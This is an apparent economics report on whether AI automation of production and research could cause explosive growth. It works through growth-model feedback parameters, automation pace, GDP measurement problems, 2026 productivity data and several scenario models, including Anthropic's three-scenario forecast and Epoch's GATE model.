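θₗ and θₖ are the percentage gains in the productivity of people and machines from 1% more ideas, and sₖ is capital's share of income. The fraction λ/(1−φ) is 1/3, so 1% more research spending eventually produces a third of 1% more ideas. The bracket comes to about 2.85 in the private business calibration. Of this, 0.5 comes from people getting better at their tasks. The other 2.35 comes from machines, and includes the extra capital that higher output pays for.

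Multiplying 1/3 by 2.85 gives a Φ of 0.95. A 1% rise in output therefore funds research that eventually raises output by another 0.95%, which leads to another 0.90%, and so on. These shrinking gains add up to about 20%. If machines improve as they have in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06, so each gain is roughly twice the one before, and nothing in the model stops the acceleration.

If Φ is below 1, growth of income per person settles in the long run at Φ × n/(1−Φ), where n is now the population growth rate. Jones and Tonetti set n at 1%, so a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19% a year, though the economy would take centuries to approach that rate. Long-run growth drops to 9% if Φ is 0.9 and to 4% if Φ is 0.8. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero.

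In the private business calibration, small differences in the inputs determine whether Φ is above or below 1. Φ would exceed 1 if capital's share of income settled at 38% instead of 36%, and the measured share in 2023 was already 42%. At 42%, Φ would be about 1.16 and growth would eventually explode.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the time until income becomes infinite as roughly 1 divided by the product of (Φ−1) and the initial growth rate. With a Φ of 1.16 and initial growth of 2%, this takes about 300 years, so it would hardly affect anyone now alive. For the computer calibration, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because weak links slow the early stages. For forecasts of the next few decades, how far Φ is above 1 and how fast the economy is already growing matter much more than whether Φ is above 1 at all.

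### When several fields of research help one another

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

A simplified economy shows why. Suppose tasks combine with σ = 1 in both research and production, so there is no ceiling. Ideas get harder to find, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and the population grows 1% a year. The table gives long-run growth of income per person.

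| Share of research done by machines | Machines do a third of production | Half | 60% | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Half | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| All | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | explosive |

The figures start below the actual 2% because the example leaves out other sources of growth, such as the rising share of people who work in research. If machines do only a third of production, fully automated research doubles growth, but only to 1% a year. The extra output from new ideas can be used to build more machines, but production also needs other inputs. If machines do more than two thirds of production, fully automated research makes growth explode.

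Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion with a model in which discoveries in one field of research can help another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers run more experiments. This technological loop adds to an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

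In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of research in other fields. A growth singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit in a finite time, follows within six years. Automating even 5% of other research can matter if the feedback loops are already close to the threshold. If software research returned 0.97% for every 1% of progress and the other fields added 0.05%, the total would be 1.02%, and each round of progress would be larger than the last.

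They also find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. Aghion and colleagues' formula helps explain why speed matters. As automation advances, researchers concentrate on the shrinking set of tasks that people still do, so each of those tasks gets more work. If the new ideas speed up automation, growth can keep rising even though people still do some tasks at every date. If automation slows as it reaches harder tasks, growth slows too.

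The six-year result depends most on its assumption that software research, the field that drives the loop, is fully automated. If people still did even 10% of the research, it could go at most 10 times as fast as before at σ = 0.5, or 2.7 times at σ = 0.3, until machines took over more of it. Recent AI progress has also depended partly on fast growth in spending on chips, which can't continue indefinitely unless output grows too. Six years is a short time to build new equipment, so the early acceleration would have to come mainly from software.

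Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are rough judgments, not calculations, and they draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so they don't independently confirm the simulation. The order is still informative because software can improve fastest but may run short of computing power, while chip production is slow to expand but supplies the computing power that the other two loops need.

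### Coey's criticisms, with numbers

Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti's model is reasonable for measuring past automation but unlikely to change the minds of AI optimists, because nothing in it is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey suggests several changes, and their effects are easy to estimate in the private business calibration.

Inventors could aim their research at the bottlenecks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve every task by the same formula. If directed research doubled the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks, from 0.5% to 1% a year, Φ would rise to about 1.12. By the rough formula, that puts an explosion more than 400 years away. If some tasks stayed human forever, growth would eventually settle at 1% a year instead of 0.5%. Directed research would have to do much more than this to matter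 soon, for example by letting machines take over the tasks entirely.

Coey also doubts that λ and φ would stay the same once AI did research. AI could help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better projects, which would raise λ. But λ is already 1, so raising it would mean that doubling research spending more than doubled the flow of new ideas. φ has more room to change. At φ = −1, Φ is 1.4 and income becomes infinite in a little over a century, starting from 2% growth. At φ = 0, where old discoveries no longer make new ones harder, Φ is 2.9 and the time falls to about 27 years. The rough formula gave too short a time for the computer calibration and may do so here. Even so, no other value Coey questions has as large an effect.

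Adding digital workers, as he suggests, changes less than it seems. In this model, machines and people already replace one another within each task, so a digital worker is another kind of machine. It helps only if it can do tasks that existing machines can't, or do the same tasks more cheaply, which amounts to faster automation.

Coey's objection about self-improving AI is harder to answer within Jones and Tonetti's model. That model has a single stock of ideas, so research on AI can't advance faster than research on tractors or concrete. Davidson and colleagues model the fields separately and get a singularity within years instead of decades. The two teams also assume different speeds of automation, so separating the fields may not explain the whole gap.

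### Does history limit the pace?

Jones and Tonetti call their two calibrations extremes and say the real path probably lies between them. They estimate that past automation ranged from 1.6% of the remaining tasks a year in retail to 4.2% in the computer industry. The rate in software rose substantially over the period, so the pace within an industry can change.

In the model, while capital's share of income holds steady, income per person grows at 0.5% a year (the rate at which people improve) plus x/(1−σ), where x is the pace of automation. The table leaves out the historical drag, so growth in the first row is above the actual 2%.

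| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth, σ = 0.3 | Growth, σ = 0.5 | Years for the human share to fall from 19% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 109 |
| 4% | 6.2% | 8.5% | 46 |
| 14% | 20.5% | 28.5% | 13 |
| 21% | 30.5% | 42.5% | 9 |

For the economy to grow 30% a year, firms would therefore have to automate about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year if σ = 0.3, or about 15% if σ = 0.5. No industry in the data has come close to that pace. Someone who expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 could accept the model's equations and still forecast explosive growth by assuming much faster automation.

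Historical data can't show whether such a pace is possible, because they include no earlier machine that learned many kinds of work at once. The record is still a reason for caution, since people have expected rapid automation before and firms have never automated tasks at anything like 20% a year. The computer calibration is best read as what would happen if the whole economy matched the fastest sector on record, not as an upper limit.

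### Is σ = 0.3 right for research?

Jones and Tonetti take their value of σ from studies of capital and labour in ordinary production. They use it for research too, because ideas in their model come from the same goods as everything else. Nobody has measured σ between research tasks in the same way.

The paper's approximation of Φ is (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%, where 3% is the growth rate of total output.

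| Automation pace | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% a year, half of ChatGPT's estimate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% a year, private business | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% a year, computer industry | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

At the private business pace, Φ crosses 1 when σ is about 0.32, so 0.3 is just below that threshold. But even if σ were raised to 0.5, income would take more than 150 years to become infinite, starting from 2% growth. Moving from the private business pace to the computer industry's pace has a much larger effect than any plausible change in σ.

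σ may be lower in research than elsewhere. More analysis can't shorten a five-year study of a heart drug, because doctors need to see what happens to patients in the fifth year. Charles Jones also expects people to keep deciding which hypotheses to test. But researchers can sometimes replace an experiment with a calculation. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts protein shapes that used to take months to determine in a laboratory. Removing this bottleneck let researchers start on later tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein, which found that after AlphaFold 2 came out, basic research increased more on proteins whose structure had been unknown than on those with known structures.

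Other evidence that Bazzichi and colleagues collect is less encouraging. In drug research, AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and for companies with enough expertise to discard its false positives. A 2026 study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Some of the difference in papers may reflect which scientists choose to use AI. If AI caused the rest, output per researcher can rise a lot without a matching rise in new ideas, because people crowd into subjects where data is plentiful.

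Bazzichi and colleagues' own model has a further obstacle that does not depend on σ, since their research tasks combine with σ equal to 1. A company that makes a discovery earns profits only until a rival makes a better one. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies at first try to combine more distant ideas. Beyond a certain point, rivals catch up so quickly that these ambitious projects stop being profitable, and under some conditions companies turn to small improvements instead. Discoveries still come more often, but each adds less, and in some of their simulations the growth of knowledge slows.

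## How quickly gains spread, and how GDP records them

A discovery adds to output only once firms put it to use. They have to adopt the new technology, reorganise work around it and train people to use it, which took decades with earlier inventions. Even after the gain arrives, the national accounts may understate how much people benefit.

### Electric motors

Mary Daly (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts nearly 100 years between Michael Faraday's first electric current, around 1830, and the time electricity lifted productivity growth. The first generating stations opened in the 1880s, but the gains didn't peak until the 1920s. *AI's productivity promise*, in Mint, attributes the turning point to the redesign of factory floors.

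A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so owners had to place the machines where the belts could reach. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft and belts. They saved some coal but didn't change how the work was done. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and an owner whose steam engine still ran well had little reason to hurry.

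An insurer that uses AI to write letters but leaves the rest of its claims process alone is in a similar position to the factory with one big motor. In a February speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) predicted that firms would have to reorganise, retrain workers and pay for experiments, some of which would fail, before they got the full benefit of AI.

A slow spread does not make the final gain smaller. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, with its contribution to growth depending on how fast the economy reaches that level. If AI eventually did all cognitive work, and workers and capital had time to move, output in the three-group example would rise 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3 and fourfold at σ = 0.5. If those gains took 40 years to spread, as electricity did after the first generating stations, they would add 2.5 and 3.5 percentage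 points to annual growth, and either would more than double the American growth rate.

Mint expects AI to spread faster than electricity because people already have computers, smartphones and fast connections. It also notes that computers took less time than electricity to affect productivity. But factory owners could buy electric motors long before they knew how to arrange a factory around them, and a firm that buys an AI subscription in minutes may likewise need years to redesign its work. Firms can usually change office procedures, though, without putting up a new building.

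### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes time away from ordinary work. Statisticians count the hours spent on it but mostly do not count the new procedures and skills as output, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

Suppose that for five years a firm's staff spend part of their time redesigning the work. Each 1% of a year's working time spent on this raises output per hour of ordinary work by half a percentage point from the next year onward.

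| Year | Time spent reorganising | Output per hour of ordinary work | Measured output per hour of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2% | 100 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 4% | 101 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 6% | 103 | 96.8 |
| 4 | 4% | 106 | 101.8 |
| 5 | 2% | 108 | 105.8 |
| 6 | 0% | 109 | 109.0 |

After three years, measured productivity is 3% below where it started, so the project looks like a failure. In the fourth year, productivity rises by 5%, but about two of those five points come from staff returning to their ordinary work. The statistics understate progress early on and overstate it later.

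The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. GDP growth is understated by one percentage point in a given year only if firms' uncounted spending on reorganising rises by 1% of output that year. For that to happen five years in a row, this spending must be 5% of output higher by the fifth year. The J-curve could conceivably hide a modest speed-up, but not a doubling of output.

The idea is also hard to disprove while a technology is young. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) reported that Syverson had told an audience at the Dallas Fed that year that the history of technology was one of lags. He and others thought the economy was going through an invisible transition, after which productivity growth would return to near its old trend. Growth did pick up, but an economist could have given the same explanation for any technology that had not yet raised productivity,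 including one that never would.

### How many firms use AI

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of points every eight months, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would reach half in about three and a half years. Barr notes that the true figure may be higher, because some people use AI at work without telling their managers.

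A company that uses AI may not gain much from it. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey covers companies in many countries and relies on managers' own judgment of what AI contributed. Barr adds that some firms have tried AI and given it up.

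In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, which surveyed executives at typical American firms. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. A J-curve would produce this gap, but so would executives overrating a tool they chose to buy.

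The executives also attributed their gains mostly to new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. A column on the same survey, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, reports that most firms rent AI from suppliers and have invested little in capital of their own. They expect small effects on employment overall, with fewer clerical jobs and more technical ones. Firms seem to be adding AI to their existing operations more than reorganizing around it, as factories did when they first installed a single big motor.

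### How real GDP counts a good that becomes cheap

Real GDP is meant to measure how much an economy produces after removing changes in the general level of prices. Adding up unlike goods requires weights, and statisticians use each good's share of spending. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares and g₁ and g₂ the growth rates of two goods, then

growth of real GDP = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂

A good that makes up 20% of spending and grows by 10% adds two percentage points to GDP growth. Because these shares change, American statisticians update them every year and link the yearly growth rates into a *chained index*. When tasks or goods are complements, a good's share of spending falls as it becomes abundant, as computers' share of income has, so its further growth gets less weight in GDP growth.

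In an economy with two goods and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them, people start with one unit of each good, priced at $1 each. If the quantity of the first good rises to 100 while the second stays at one, the first good's price falls to a ten-thousandth of the second's.

At the starting prices, the economy's output was worth $2 and is now worth $101, a 50.5-fold rise. At the final prices, with the second good still at $1, the original output was worth $1.0001 and the new output is worth $1.01, a rise of only 1%. A chained index that updates the shares continuously gives a factor of 1.98, the same as the production function gave for a hundredfold rise at this σ.

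Official US statistics measure growth in yearly steps rather than continuously. For each pair of neighbouring years, statisticians calculate the growth factor at the first year's prices and again at the second year's, then take the square root of the product. So if the first good grows by the same factor each year until it reaches 100 units, measured growth over the whole period depends on how many years that takes.

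| Years for the hundredfold rise | Rise in output on an annual chained index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1-fold |
| 2 | 3.3-fold |
| 4 | 2.3-fold |
| 10 | 2.03-fold |

A very sudden rise would therefore look larger in the official figures than the same rise spread over a decade, even though people would end up with the same goods. This overstatement almost disappears when the rise takes ten years.

Of the three factors, 1.98 is the best for judging whether total output has jumped. Buyers would be as well off with 1.98 units of both goods as they are with 100 of one and one of the other. The factor of 50.5 is too high because it mostly reflects the increased quantity of a good that people no longer want much more of. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of oceans turning into orange juice. An index at the old prices would record an enormous boom, but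 people would only gain free orange juice. The factor of 1.01 is too low because it values everything people gained at the price the good has after becoming plentiful.

Whether a 1.98-fold increase counts as an economic discontinuity depends on how long it takes. Over ten years, chained growth averages 7% a year, well above the American trend but far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Measured at starting prices, the same change averages 48% a year, well above that threshold. Chained growth would also fall from about 23% in the first year to a near-stagnant 0.6% in the tenth, even though the first good grew by 58% every year.

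### New goods

The chained index is a reliable guide to living standards only if everyone would divide a given budget in the same proportions and keep those proportions as they got richer. Economists call such preferences homothetic, and the production function used so far has the same property. In reality, people spend a smaller share of their budgets on food as they get richer.

Trammell shows how far real GDP can stray from how well off people are. He imagines an economy that produces only food, which grows 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1% a year. As people fill up on food, they spend more and more of their money on quartets, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. People are better off than if nobody had invented quartets, because they have the same amount of food and also have music, but real GDP is lower. If the quartets then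 disappeared, real GDP would fall further and stay below that of a world with the same food that had never had quartets.

In another of Trammell's examples, every good eventually becomes free, but people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Anyone can already open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books. Real GDP in this model grows at a constant rate forever while one good after another becomes unlimited. Trammell regards new goods as a bottleneck that economists tend to overlook and that AI could keep renewing. He also thinks it would be absurd to conclude from steady GDP growth that AI had not changed much.

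Statisticians also have to decide whether a cheap AI service is the same good as the human service it replaces. Suppose a taxpayer used to pay an accountant $200 for a tax return and now pays $20 for an AI program that does it equally well. If statisticians treat the two as the same good, they record a 90% fall in price and no change in real output. If they treat the program as a new good, they record $180 less output, even though the taxpayer gets an equally good return. In both cases, anything the accountant produces in the freed time counts as extra output.

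One remedy is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a good. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use such surveys to build a measure called GDP-B, with B for benefits. In slides presented at the British statistics centre ESCoE (2025), Brynjolfsson argues that GDP-B matters most for free goods such as Wikipedia and new ones such as smartphones. If someone uses a free AI tutor and would want $600 a year to go without it, GDP-B can count that $600, while GDP counts little or nothing. Trammell agrees that perfect surveys would solve the usual problem with new goods, but he thinks they would not solve the one in the quartet example, because it comes from preferences that change with income.

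### Measuring well-being through the value of a life

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose inferring well-being from what people will pay to stay alive, without using real GDP. Economists already estimate the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), mostly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,370 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this VSL for 2024.

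Someone who expects a better life should pay more to keep it. But people also pay more when an extra dollar means less to them, so the VSL can rise without any improvement in life. Trammell and Jones therefore start from the relation

VSL = lifetime well-being ÷ the value of an extra dollar

Nobody can observe the value of an extra dollar directly, but interest rates reveal how fast it falls. If people discount the future at a rate ρ (rho) of 1% a year and can earn 4.7% by saving, they will save until an extra dollar next year is worth about 3.7% less to them than one today. With i for the interest rate, this gives

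growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the VSL + ρ − i

The formula needs no price index, so it avoids having to decide how to weight goods. It also covers anything that makes life better or worse, including new goods, health, freedom and pollution.

In their March 2026 slides, Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, and put the interest rate at 4.7%. Lifetime well-being therefore grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, which compounds to about a sevenfold rise, or about fivefold using a second estimate of the VSL. The conventional method, which assumes that each extra dollar adds less and less to well-being and ignores new goods, gives roughly a doubling.

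These results are sensitive to the interest rate. A change of one percentage point changes the growth of well-being by one point a year, which compounds to a factor of more than two over 84 years. Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term government debt plus one point. If the right rate were that debt rate plus four points, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even their baseline implies that well-being fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, despite the personal computer, the internet and large gains in life expectancy. That is a reason to doubt the inputs for those years.

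The method cannot yet detect a sudden change from AI, because its baseline has one VSL estimate a decade up to 1980 and then a single figure for 2024. It could eventually show whether people gained more from AI than GDP recorded, but an economist looking for a jump between 2027 and 2030 would still have to rely on output, prices and spending shares.

### American productivity up to late 2026

The newest official figures show a moderate pickup. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gives 2.1% over the whole year. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Output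 per hour is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace.

The same release raised the estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a revision as large as the difference between the two periods. It also reported that labour's share of output was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could lower that share, but the decline began years before generative AI existed.

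Output per hour can rise because firms give workers more equipment or because they use everything they have more efficiently. Economists separate the two as follows:

growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + capital's share × growth of capital per hour

If capital earns 35% of income and capital per hour grows 3% a year, output per hour grows about 1% a year without any gain in efficiency. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that total factor productivity, which measures efficiency, has grown much more slowly than output per hour since 2022. This suggests that much of the recent gain in output per hour came from investment, including spending on data centres.

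The San Francisco economists also used a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, they estimated a 57% chance that the economy was in a high-growth period judging by output per hour, but only 21% judging by total factor productivity. The two measures diverged in a similar way in 1996, before the computer boom was clear in the data, and the economists could not confirm that boom either when they ran the model only on data up to 1997. This gives some reason for optimism, but it is a single precedent, and an investment boom that never raised efficiency would look much the same at this stage.

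The St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Productivity rose about 3.9% in 2023 and 2024 together, so AI would account for more than a quarter of the rise, though Fortune calls the estimate modest. At the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a few industries produced most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI grew faster, but AI adoption explained little of the overall pickup.

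The national accounts have no line for AI, so estimates of its effect are sensitive to researchers' choices. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* uses industry data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP. Its main estimate suggests that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs. A second version, with different assumptions about when AI became widespread, gives weaker results.

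In their Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues assemble data on data-centre investment, AI companies' revenue, adoption and prices, and survey other economists' research on jobs and productivity. They conclude from existing studies, rather than a new estimate of their own, that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects eventually. They published the paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

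A new data centre counts towards GDP as investment during construction, before anyone uses it to produce anything. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to lift overall inflation. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November that he expected new technology to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*.

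### Bottlenecks or slow adoption

We can't tell from these figures whether bottlenecks are holding AI back or adoption has barely begun, because by Hulten's theorem σ has almost no effect on output while AI's contribution is small. Suppose AI has made people 25% more productive at tasks that account for 2% of all costs. Output rises by 0.40% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.47% if σ is 2. The revision to the second quarter of 2026 alone changed the measured level of productivity by more than twice that difference.

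Economists at Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but a gain of about 30% in two particular uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Either bottlenecks or slow adoption could explain this. Bottlenecks would explain it if workers who saved time on those two uses were left waiting for other tasks to be finished. Slow adoption would explain it if few firms used AI for either. Weak demand could also keep output down while firms produced the same amount with fewer workers.

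Slow adoption is the only explanation for the weak productivity figures that has direct evidence, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gave the same reason for the minimal effect on total productivity a year earlier. Slow adoption would be enough to explain the figures even without bottlenecks. The best evidence for bottlenecks comes from software, where releases rose much less than coding, but software is a small part of the economy and its developers had not finished reorganising.

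Industries where most firms use AI for most of their cognitive work would be a better test. If bottlenecks limit output, output per hour there should rise and then level off even as AI keeps getting cheaper, and the share of spending that goes to AI should fall. If adoption was the main obstacle, output should keep rising as firms give AI more work and finish reorganising, and AI's share of spending should hold steady or grow. Few industries have gone far enough for economists to run this test.

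## What scenario models and forecasters expect

No industry has yet automated most of its cognitive work with AI, so forecasts for a whole economy depend on models or people's judgment. Economists have estimated that if AI took over most cognitive work within a few years, output would grow by from about 3% to more than 30% a year.

Economists had earlier disagreed about the effects of much weaker AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two estimates from 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of less than 1%, and theirs implies 5% to 14%. Acemoglu thought that most of the tasks AI could affect were worth little, or that AI could not yet do them reliably.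 Aghion and Bunel's range reflects different assumptions about how widely firms would adopt AI and how many tasks they could profitably automate. Gains of this size hardly depend on σ, so the gap came from different views of how much work AI would profitably take over.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The most detailed recent model comes from an institute at Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) follows the American economy to the start of 2030 in three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. The table gives the main assumptions and results.

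| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker rather than helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
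| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5, both between different tasks and between separate performances of the same task. If AI reviews some of a law firm's contracts and lawyers review the rest, the model treats the two sets of reviews as complements, just as it treats contract review and carpentry. Cheap AI reviews therefore draw little work away from the lawyers, and AI's share of the work rises only as fast as the scenario assumes. Many real clients would take the cheaper review, so a good AI might spread faster.

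Even in the extreme scenario, firms use AI for only 30% of all the tasks that labour does, a little under half of the cognitive ones. If AI did all the cognitive work for free, and workers and capital had time to adjust, output in the same model would rise about sevenfold. The three-group example gave a fourfold rise at the same σ because it counted only half of labour costs as cognitive. Korinek and colleagues count 62%, since they include all teachers, doctors and registered nurses, although much of a nurse's work is physical.

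Adding the scenario's other assumptions one at a time to the model's equations gives the following results.

| Assumption added | GDP relative to its path without AI |
|---|---|
| AI does all cognitive work for free, and workers and capital adjust fully | 7.1 times |
| Firms use AI for only about half of cognitive work | 2.0 |
| AI costs 45% as much as people, and a tenth of its use only helps a worker | 1.58 |
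| Capital is slow to grow | 1.43 |
| Displaced workers are slow to find other work | 1.32 |

The size of each step depends partly on the order of the steps, but most of the gap between sevenfold and 1.32 comes from the cognitive work that people keep. The value of σ matters much less at this stage. With σ at 0.3 and the same number of people in each kind of work, the equations give 1.29 instead of 1.32, because AI still costs nearly half as much as people. If AI did all the cognitive work for free, the same change in σ would lower the gain from sevenfold to fourfold.

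### Who supplies the capital

AI needs chips, data centres and power stations, so the gain by 2030 depends on how much investors are willing to build. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% when the rental price of capital rises by 1%. They also ran the extreme scenario with other values for this response.

| Growth in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage | Capital stock |
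|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | +34% |
| 3% | +32% | +10% | +56% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | +67% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | +82% |

All figures are relative to the path without AI. When capital is scarce, the average wage falls even though output rises by a fifth, because automation moves work from people to machines. Machine owners can then charge more, and the remaining workers have less equipment to work with.

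Even the middle value may be too high. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that AI runs mainly on computing equipment, which a world market finances and companies build in a year or two. But capital in their model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock 56% larger means about $65 trillion of extra buildings and equipment, or nearly two years of American GDP. Adding that much in the three and a half years from mid-2026 would take almost $19 trillion a year, while AI adds only about $11 trillion to GDP in 2030. Much of the money would have to come from abroad, and the model does not track who saves it. A gain of 32% by 2030 therefore looks too high, however capable AI becomes.

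### Workers, research and the years after 2030

In the extreme scenario, displaced cognitive workers find it very hard to enter other occupations. An hour spent looking for work outside their own group is 4% as effective as an hour spent looking inside it, compared with 17% in normal times. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%, and workers in other occupations earn a third more than they would have without AI.

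How quickly pay adjusts has less effect on GDP than on whether cognitive workers all take lower pay or some lose their jobs. If pay for cognitive work fell at once to the level that kept everyone employed, it would be 42% lower than without AI, and GDP would be 37% higher instead of 32%. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would stay close to its level without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed and GDP would be 29% higher.

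Research adds almost nothing by 2030 in this model. A larger economy spends more on research, but ideas get harder to find, and the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario ends up only 0.6% above its path without AI. Better ideas also don't let machines take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues count any gains from AI improving itself as part of the cost savings they assume, so they regard their estimate of the research effect as a lower bound. According to Anthropic's public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, several economists who read a draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

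The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Growth of 15% a year could not continue indefinitely after that on cognitive work alone. At σ = 0.5, output growing at that pace would reach the sevenfold ceiling about 12 years after 2030, or a fourfold ceiling after about eight. Growth would probably slow sooner, because AI never becomes completely free and capital takes time to build. The extreme scenario is therefore best read as the fast part of a one-time rise in the level of output.

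### Epoch AI's GATE model

A year earlier, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported even faster growth from a model with nearly the same σ. The model, GATE, links investment in chips and AI research to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to world output. Its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. In GATE, world output can grow more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

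Potlogea and Ho thought these results too aggressive and added three frictions. AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors face an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three frictions, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

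The ceiling formula helps explain why immobile workers don't prevent this, since the ceiling keeps rising as long as automation continues. If labour were the only input and nobody changed tasks, free automation of 40% of tasks would raise output at most 2.2-fold at GATE's σ. The ceiling would be about sixfold at 70% of tasks and about 35-fold at 90%.

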